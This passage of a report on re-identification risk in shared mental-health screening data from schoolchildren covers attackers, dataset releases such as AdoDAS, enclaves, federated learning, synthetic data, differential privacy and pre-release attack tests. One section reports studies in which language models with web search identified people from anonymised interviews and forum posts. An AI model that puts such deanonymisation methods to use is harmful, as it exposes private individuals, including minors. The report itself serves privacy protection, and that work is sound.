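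The reviewers who approved these studies had not expected this. One institution judged that the German study's data were not sensitive and could not be used to identify anyone, so it did not require a formal ethics vote. Schmitt and colleagues want reviewers to assess the risk explicitly, particularly for minors, instead of assuming that a log without content is harmless.

### What happens in larger groups

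Researchers usually test an identification method on a fairly small group, but an attacker may have to search a much larger one. Rocher and colleagues built a model that uses a method's results on small groups to predict how well it will work on larger ones. The model's two parameters measure how much the known details vary between people and how many people have rare combinations of them. If a method identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000, the model predicts that it will identify 21% in a group of 10,000.

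The model was checked against 476 sets of results. For groups ten times larger than the test group, its typical error was about 5 percentage points for exact matches on details such as age and postcode, and about 10 points for machine-learning methods such as face recognition.

Some identification methods lose accuracy much faster than others as the group grows. Recognising an author by writing style works well in a small group, but its accuracy falls quickly above 100 to 1,000 people. Face recognition loses accuracy slowly. The model predicts that Google's FaceNet could identify 62% of people from a single photograph, even when searching the faces of everyone in the world. Face recognition is less accurate for children, so the figure for pupils would probably be lower. Identification from location records also loses accuracy slowly. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale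 location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) estimates that four known points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million.

Recruiting more schools can make it harder for a stranger to find a particular pupil's record, but not for a classmate, who searches the same 24 records whether the dataset has 600 pupils or 60,000.

### What a transcript gives away

Replacing a pupil's voice leaves their words unchanged, and those words can still identify them. If a boy tells the robot that his grandmother died during the spring floods and that he now lives with his cousins, many of his classmates may know whose transcript it is.

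The odds formula also applies to facts like these. If something is true of one pupil in 100, and the attacker knows that it is true of this boy, finding it in a transcript multiplies the odds that the transcript is his by about 100, as much as the voice match did in the worked case. Two unrelated facts of this kind would raise the probability to 63% among 6,000 pupils, without any biometric software.

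Experiments with adult speech confirm that words alone can identify a speaker. *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio* (2025) cites work that recovered speakers' identities from automatic transcripts, even when they contained errors. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) examined recordings of people reading books aloud. The researchers transcribed each clip, had a synthetic voice read the text, and kept only the sequence of speech sounds, without their timing. A recogniser still had an equal error rate (EER) of 32.3%, where 50% is chance, because the books were so distinctive. The words give no such clue when every pupil reads the same passage, but they may when pupils answer an open question about a sad memory, because each answer is different.

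A stranger can use a language model to search cheaply for the person behind such details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used models with web search on interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some details. Of 125 interviews with scientists, 24 mentioned published work, and Li linked six of those to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. In several cases, the AI interviewer's follow-up questions had drawn out details that made the project recognisable only in combination. A screening robot that asks a pupil "What happened then?" could draw out identifying details in the same way.

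Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and called its removal of details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real identities. After the researchers removed the direct identifiers, a model correctly named 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. It also named nine of 33 scientists from the Anthropic interviews, as far as the researchers could verify by hand.

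In a related test that matched professional profiles to forum accounts, the share of people correctly matched at the same 90% precision fell only from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. A larger pool of candidates gives more protection against recognition by writing style. The method in this test relied mainly on facts about people's lives, which seem to stay more distinctive in a large crowd than writing style does. Having more text also made matching easier. When the researchers matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, they identified 3.1% of those with one film in common between two sets of posts, and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

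All these people were easier to find than a typical pupil. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that users who link their accounts publicly may share more than those who want to stay anonymous. The same problem affects *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), which tested models on 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages. The best models named 47% to 48% of these people. When names of people, places and organisations were masked in a sample of transcripts that models had already identified, at least one model could still identify 85.3% of them. But when Wen and Li searched for matches to all 1,250 real Anthropic interviews, they could verify only 43, or 3.4%.

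A 13-year-old has rarely written a thesis or a professional profile, so a stranger with a language model might identify even fewer pupils than that. None of these experiments used interviews with adolescents. The risk of identification may rise as pupils grow up, because if someone blogs at 20 about a childhood event they described in the interview, a model could match the two texts.

### What different attackers already hold

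Behre and colleagues judge a possible attacker by motivation, skills and resources, and consider the available outside information separately. For a school screening file, people with the least technical skill may have the best outside information.

| Attacker | What they already hold | What makes it harder for them |
|---|---|---|
| Classmate | Class, sex, age, familiar faces and voices, stories from school | Getting access to the file |
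| School | The register, timetable, photographs and pastoral notes | Confidentiality duties and limits on who may open the file |
| Data broker | Names, addresses, dates of birth and perhaps phone logs for many people | Not knowing pupils' classes or who took part |
| Researcher | The file itself, technical skill and perhaps other datasets | Contracts, and usually no reason to look |

A headteacher who learns that an unnamed year 9 pupil talked about suicide has a far better reason than a stranger to try to identify the pupil. Parents also have a motive, and could recognise their own child from a single sentence about home.

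A data broker is a company that buys and sells personal information. It could try to match thousands of records at once, but many pupils in the file would be missing from its own data. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how this affects precision, the share of reported matches that are right:

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a broker correctly names 60% of the pupils in the file whom it also has in its own data, and wrongly names 3% of them. Suppose it also gives a name for 5% of the pupils it has no data on. If the broker has data on every pupil in the file, 95% of its matches are right, but if it has data on only one in ten, 56% are.

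A researcher can recognise somebody without trying. For example, a student coding videos for a university project in her home town may recognise a neighbour's son, and no contract can prevent that.

### How often it happens

Few attacks on health research data have been documented. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, from 2011, found 14 successful attacks on datasets of all kinds, mostly by researchers testing whether it was possible. According to *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, only six of these involved health data, and only one of those six targeted a dataset that met an existing standard for removing identifiers. That attack identified about 13 people in 100,000. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, who wrote the review, disclosed in a *Correction* (2015) that all of them did paid or public consulting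 on de-identification and that El Emam had founded a company, Privacy Analytics.

Later searches also found little evidence of health data being re-identified. Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022) searched US news from September 2016 to September 2021 for coverage of re-identification. Their paper, *Global healthcare fairness*, argues for more data sharing. Of the 186 stories they found, 23 discussed an actual case, and none of those cases involved health data. Behre and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2024 and found a "very small number" of attempts on patient data.

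*Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* describes a real case outside research. A Canadian broadcaster obtained a government database of suspected drug reactions, matched one record to published obituaries, identified a 26-year-old woman who had died, and contacted her family for a story about the drug.

The low count is fairly good evidence that strangers seldom attack tables of medical data, but weaker evidence about face videos and recorded chats from schools. Behre and colleagues left image and signal data out of their method, and a search of journals and newspapers would not find a case where a pupil recognised a friend's voice and told a few others. Ito and colleagues point out that re-identification leaves no trace for the data's owner to detect.

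A thief who steals a file containing names doesn't need these methods to identify anyone. Behre and colleagues cite 725 US health data breaches in 2023, involving more than 133 million records. For many pupils, the school's named copy of the results may pose a greater risk than the coded file that researchers share.

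## Sharing the data with less risk

Many projects with minors' data now compromise by withholding the recordings and sharing what software has computed from them. The 2026 AdoDAS challenge is probably the clearest example so far. Its organisers let research teams from around the world build screening models on data from 6,000 pupils without giving them any recordings. The challenge drew 191 registrations, and 95 teams achieved an eligible score on the main screening task.

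### What AdoDAS released

The pupils came from ten schools. Each made four recordings, first reading a fable aloud and then talking about the previous day, a happy memory and a sad memory. Guardians had consented in writing and the pupils had assented. The organisers released some data but withheld all audio, video and identifiable frames.

| Released | What it contains | What it could give away |
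|---|---|---|
| Speech embeddings | A network's summary of the sound | The speaker |
| Acoustic measures | Pitch, loudness, the spectrum of the voice, when the pupil spoke | Sex, rough age, parts of the voice |
| Visual embeddings | A network's summary of the picture | The face, perhaps the room |
| Head and body pose, facial behaviour | Position and movement | Habits of movement |
| Transcripts of the three open answers | The pupil's words | Family events, places, friends |
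| Coded identifiers | Codes for the pupil, school and class | Which 24 or so pupils belong together |

The features that follow a recording through time share a rate of 25 steps a second, so a one-minute answer yields 1,500 steps.

Luo and colleagues, who ran the challenge, warn that the text and embeddings may still reveal a pupil's identity, school, recording conditions or demographic details. They list identity-leakage tests, which measure how well someone can recognise people from released features, among the priorities for future work. They gave the teams the files without publishing such a test.

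The speech embeddings are worrying because they may identify the speaker. In *SUPERB* (2021), Yang and colleagues tested several general-purpose speech networks. They left each network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its embeddings. With HuBERT-large, a version of which AdoDAS teams used for Chinese, the classifier picked the right speaker out of 1,251 about 90% of the time. Accuracy may be lower for AdoDAS, because the speakers in *SUPERB* were mostly adults and the classifier could draw on every layer of the network.

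The reading task may make matching easier. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DASWeave*, the runner-up's account of its model, that all pupils read the same words, so the reading reflects each pupil's habitual voice and expression. They used it as a baseline for judging the other answers. The same qualities would make the reading useful to an attacker who wanted to compare voices.

The files also held more background information than the organisers' description suggests. *DynaBridge* (Teng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), another entry, mentions family structure, only-child status, and changes in school performance and emotional state. These fields covered the 4,800 of the 6,000 pupils who were in the training and validation data. Classmates know most of these things about each other. If a third of the 12 girls in a class are only children and one in ten lives with a single parent,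 the expected number who fit both is 12 × 1/3 × 1/10 = 0.4, so a girl who does fit both is usually the only one.

### What the scores can't tell

The challenge ranked teams by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2 × true alarms / (2 × true alarms + false alarms + missed cases)

The organisers scored models by F1 averaged over depression, anxiety and stress, where a perfect score is 1. Their baseline, which used only the voice and face features, scored 0.4604, and the best team scored 0.5921. A program that flagged every pupil would score about 0.34 at this group's rates of all three.

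These scores can't show how much accuracy was lost when the organisers withheld the recordings, because nobody has published a score for the same pupils with the recordings. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that teams can't retrain the speech and vision networks on the original signal, and that the release may lack fine detail. The rise from 0.46 to 0.59 came from better use of the same release, probably in part from using the transcripts, which the baseline ignored. When Chen and colleagues removed the language model that processed all of a pupil's answers together with descriptions of their behaviour, the system's mean F1 on 600 validation pupils fell from 0.604 to 0.560, the largest drop from removing any one component.

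The organisers could settle the question themselves by training one model on the released features and another on the recordings, then comparing them on the same 1,200 test pupils. If the model trained on recordings scored 0.60 and the one trained on features scored 0.59, other teams would have a strong reason to keep their recordings private. A gap of 0.15 would make the decision much harder.

A team can reduce the data further by sharing only summary statistics of each recording. In the empathy study by Hasan and colleagues, the best model using frame-by-frame features had an AUC of 0.827 on people it had not seen before, compared with 0.669 for the best model using summaries. Their accuracy was much closer, at about 91 and 89 correct out of 122 recordings. The two models were also of different types, and summaries did slightly better when the training data could include other recordings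 of the same person. With 42 participants, the study can't settle whether using summaries would make a screening model much worse or barely affect it.

### Infants' landmarks and sound

*ASD-FEAT* (Liaqat, Helvaci and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar release of data from much younger children. Between 2009 and 2019, researchers looking for early signs of autism filmed 318 children at ages 6 to 36 months in three-minute play sessions with a parent or an examiner. Clinicians diagnosed 54 of the children with autism, and some of the 318 are now teenagers.

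The release contains 68 facial landmarks and 56 eye landmarks per frame, gaze direction, facial muscle movements, embeddings of the video and a spectrogram of the sound, along with each child's sex, age at the visit and diagnosis. Parents consented to research use. The licence bans attempts at re-identification, but nobody has to apply for access or sign an agreement.

Liaqat and colleagues give two different accounts of the risk. In the main text, they concede that "some residual risk may remain", but in the dataset's datasheet they write that, to their knowledge, re-identification is "infeasible with current techniques". Their reasons are that the landmarks are sparse and contain no skin texture, the video embeddings are abstract, and the sound has "reduced resolution".

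Averaging would make the landmarks more precise, but a toddler's face changes quickly, so the argument is reasonable for the landmarks. The video embeddings are harder to judge without trying a re-identification attack on them.

The protection is much weaker for the sound. The spectrogram records the strength of 112 frequency bands 200 times a second, or 22,400 numbers per second. HiFi-GAN, a widely used speech generator from 2020, needs only 80 bands about 86 times a second to produce speech that listeners rate almost as highly as a real recording. An attacker would have to adapt such a program to this format, and speech reconstructed from a playroom recording would be rougher, but it is still misleading to call the spectrogram low-resolution.

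The adult is also audible. In 1,358 of the 1,886 sessions, the child played with a parent, who may well have said the child's name. The parent's voice will have changed far less since then than the child's, and someone who recognised it would learn the child's diagnosis. Liaqat and colleagues could remove this risk by releasing only the times when the child made a sound, which trained coders have already marked. Other researchers could not then use the data to build a better detector of infant sounds, but they could still study how often each child vocalised.

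### Choosing who gets the files

A data holder can also leave the files unchanged and restrict who receives them. Researchers usually apply to a committee and then sign a contract. Hallaj and colleagues list the drawbacks: the review takes time, it can exclude people without a recognised institution, and access may end if the committee stops operating. Some projects ask only for a signature. Another depression challenge, described in MPDD-AVG Challenge's *MPDD-AVG 2026* (2026), is open to researchers from any organisation, but a full-time faculty member or researcher must sign the licence.

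AI-READI, Hallaj and colleagues' diabetes project, tries to keep access quick while making each user accountable. It withholds some data, such as postcodes and health records, for a separate set that requires a data use agreement. To get the public set, a researcher goes through five steps:

1. The researcher logs in through a system that confirms their name and institution.
2. They accept a licence that bans re-identification, sharing outside their institution and models that memorise the data.
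3. They attest to the main terms word by word.
4. They describe what they will do with the data, and the project posts this online next to their name.
5. They receive files with a hidden watermark unique to them, so that the project can trace a leak.

By April 2025 the project had recorded 422 instances of access. The fourth step would suit screening data particularly well, because a pupil who turned 18 could look up who had used their recordings and for what. The drawbacks are modest. The login system can't verify people outside academia, and some researchers may not want their plans made public.

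Once a researcher has downloaded the files, only the contract and the fear of being caught protect the participants. A watermark helps if a stolen file turns up, but it doesn't prevent a researcher from recognising someone by chance. AI-READI warns participants that if they withdraw, data it has already shared may stay in circulation.

The project leaves sex and ethnicity out of its public dataset to prevent findings that could stigmatise groups. Doing the same would have limited benefit for a screening team, because a voice embedding usually reveals sex anyway.

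### Letting researchers in without letting data out

A secure environment, or enclave, is a computer system in which approved researchers can analyse the data but not download it. *All of Us*, a large US health research programme, works this way. Hallaj and colleagues consider it perhaps the most secure of the usual options and also the most expensive, because the data holder may have to pay for the computing. Researchers also find it harder to combine the data with their own.

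Of these arrangements, only an enclave would let outsiders work with the original recordings at an acceptable risk. They could retrain a speech network on the pupils' voices inside the enclave and take out only a table of results. They could still see and hear the pupils, so a project should show them faces only if their work requires it.

Results can also reveal information about individual pupils. If one table reports five flagged pupils in a class and a later table reports four after a boy has moved away, anyone who knows he left can tell that he was flagged. Staff therefore need to check what leaves the enclave and refuse to release figures for very small groups. A trained model is much harder to check than a table, because nobody can tell from its weights which pupils' data it has memorised.

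### Processing on the device

The tablet that films a pupil can also analyse the video. It holds the video in memory, computes the features or the score, sends only those to the server and erases the video. Because the server never receives the recording, nobody can steal it from there.

If the landmark software turns out to fail on pupils with glasses, the team cannot correct the data, because it has no video on which to rerun the software. The model must also be small enough to run on a tablet, and the school has to trust that the next software update will not start uploading video. An independent technician can test this by monitoring what the tablet sends.

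The remaining risk depends on what the tablet sends. Frame-by-frame features carry the same risks as they would in any other release. If only a score leaves the tablet, the risk is far lower, but the score is still health data about a named pupil. Sending only a score could work for a screening service, but it would leave a research project with no dataset to study.

### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model while each school keeps its own recordings. A central server sends the model to every school, and a computer there trains it on local pupils and returns the changed weights. The server then averages them, giving more influence to schools with more pupils. With ten schools that have n₁ to n₁₀ pupils and return weights w₁ to w₁₀, the new model is

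w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n₁₀w₁₀) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₁₀)

and the process repeats, often hundreds of times.

A model's weights can reveal who was in the training data. Tomashenko, Mdhaffar and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Privacy attacks for automatic speech recognition acoustic models in a federated learning framework*. They adapted a speech recogniser to individual speakers from recorded talks, then tried to tell from the adapted weights alone which models belonged to the same person. Their equal error rate was 1% to 2%, about as low as that of many systems that use recordings of the voice.

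The speakers in the experiment were adults, and each model was trained on one person's data. An update from a school would combine data from several hundred pupils and should reveal much less about any of them. If the training ran on each pupil's own phone, conditions would be close to those in the experiment. Secure aggregation helps by ensuring that the server can read only the combined update, but the finished model may still reveal who took part.

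Federated learning also stores the recordings in places that may protect them poorly. If ten schools took part, each would need a capable computer and someone to secure it, and would have to keep its videos until training ended. For school screening, one well-run enclave at a university may well be safer. Federated learning makes more sense for hospitals, which already hold sensitive records and have staff to protect them.

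### Synthetic data

A team can train a generator on real pupils' data and publish the synthetic records it produces. Synthetic data appeals to ethics committees because no record belongs to a real person, but a generator that fits its training data too closely can reproduce real people's data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues recovered near-copies of training images from image generators, including photographs of real people.

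Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022) examined tables, including hospital records, instead of pictures in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*. Unusual people often remained exposed, and methods that protected them made the data less useful. It was also hard to predict which people a given generator would expose. This is a serious problem for screening because the unusual pupils matter most. A generator that omits the patterns specific to the few pupils with severe depression protects them, but a model trained on its output will be worse at finding others like them.

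Researchers can still use synthetic data to write and debug their programs outside an enclave, then run the finished programs on real pupils' data inside it. The synthetic data only needs the right format for this, so the team can keep it crude enough to be safe.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only protection here that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It requires that the published result would have been almost as likely if any one person had been missing from the data. Formally, a randomised method M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set of possible results S,

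P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values giving stronger protection. A result can raise an attacker's odds that a particular pupil took part by a factor of at most e^ε. In the table, the attacker initially puts the chance at 50%.

| ε | Largest factor | Attacker's highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
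| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks usually achieve less. Still, a developer who advertises "differential privacy" with an ε of 8 formally guarantees very little protection.

For a simple count, the method adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε. At an ε of 1, the count of five flagged pupils in the class might become four or six, and nobody could tell from a change of one whether the boy who moved away was among them. At an ε of 0.1, the average error is ten, which makes the count for a class useless but hardly matters for a count of 800 across a city. Each further release weakens the protection, because the epsilons add up.

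To train a neural network this way, developers limit how much each person's data can shift the weights at each step, then add noise to the combined shift. They usually accept a second number, δ, which allows a very small departure from the guarantee. They must also calculate ε for each person rather than each recording. If a pupil has four recordings, each with an ε of 1, the pupil's ε can be as high as 4, and the factor rises from 2.7 to about 55.

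In *Differential privacy enables fair and accurate AI-based analysis of speech disorders*, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024) tested differential privacy on 200 hours of speech from 2,839 German speakers. Accuracy fell by at most 3.85% at strong privacy settings. They also reconstructed identifiable speech from the training updates of an unprotected model, and found that differential privacy reduced that risk. The loss of accuracy differed by age, so a screening team should check accuracy for its youngest pupils separately. It should also expect a larger loss if it has only a few hundred participants, because the noise has to hide each person among fewer others.

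Differential privacy protects models and statistics well, but it can't make detailed records of individual pupils, like those in AdoDAS, both private and useful. At an ε of 1, a pupil's published record would have to be nearly as likely to have come from any other pupil, which would make it almost useless for learning who is depressed.

### A test before release

A team that wants to publish features can attack them first. It has an advantage over any outsider, because it knows the right answers.

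The AdoDAS organisers could start with their existing data, treating each pupil's reading as the named sample and one of the open answers as the unknown one, then counting how often software pairs them correctly. This would be a little too easy, because the shared microphone and room would help the software match the two. As with landmark files, a second recording weeks later would be a better test, ideally of about 200 pupils on an ordinary phone. The attackers should train their software on the released type of feature and on children's voices and faces. They should also try the transcripts, and then all the data types together.

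Next, the team should vary what the attacker knows and compare the results with a limit that it has written down in advance. For publishing clinical trial reports, the European Medicines Agency has suggested a maximum risk of 0.09, about one in 11. With that limit, the strongest match a release can allow, expressed as a likelihood ratio, is

(0.09 / 0.91) × (number of candidates − 1)

For a dataset like AdoDAS, with an average of 600 pupils per school and equal numbers of girls and boys, this gives:

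| What the attacker knows about a girl | Candidates | Chance of a lucky guess | Strongest match allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| She took part | 6,000 | 0.02% | 593 |
| Her school | 600 | 0.2% | 59 |
| Her school and sex | 300 | 0.3% | 30 |
| Her class | 24 | 4% | 2.3 |
| Her class and sex | 12 | 8% | 1.1 |

A voice match with a ratio of 100 would pass if the attacker were a stranger, but fail if the attacker knew the school and could identify it in the file. If the attacker can also identify the class, almost any match fails. The team should therefore remove class codes, even though Teng and colleagues used them to improve their predictions. It should then check whether the attacker can work out the classes from background noise or lighting, since classmates are often recorded in the same room on the same day.

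An average success rate can hide pupils who are easy to identify. If an attack has a 1% chance of identifying each of 5,940 pupils and a 90% chance for each of the other 60, the average is just under 2%. A team that reported only the average would publish the records of those 60 pupils. It should repeat the attack with different clips and report the success rate for the most exposed pupils. Because a few pupils will look exposed by chance, it should confirm that rate with clips it did not use to select them. It should also report results by sex, age, accent and disability. If the attack identifies none of the pupils in a small test of 200, the true average could still be about 3/200, or 1.5%.

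If the release fails, the team can drop the embeddings, share summaries, disguise the voice or face before computing features, or move the data to an enclave, and then run the attack again. The team should set the limit beforehand, because by this stage it will have spent years on the dataset and will want it to pass. An outside group should run the final attack with the best recogniser available that month, and the team should leave a margin below the limit because later recognisers will be better.
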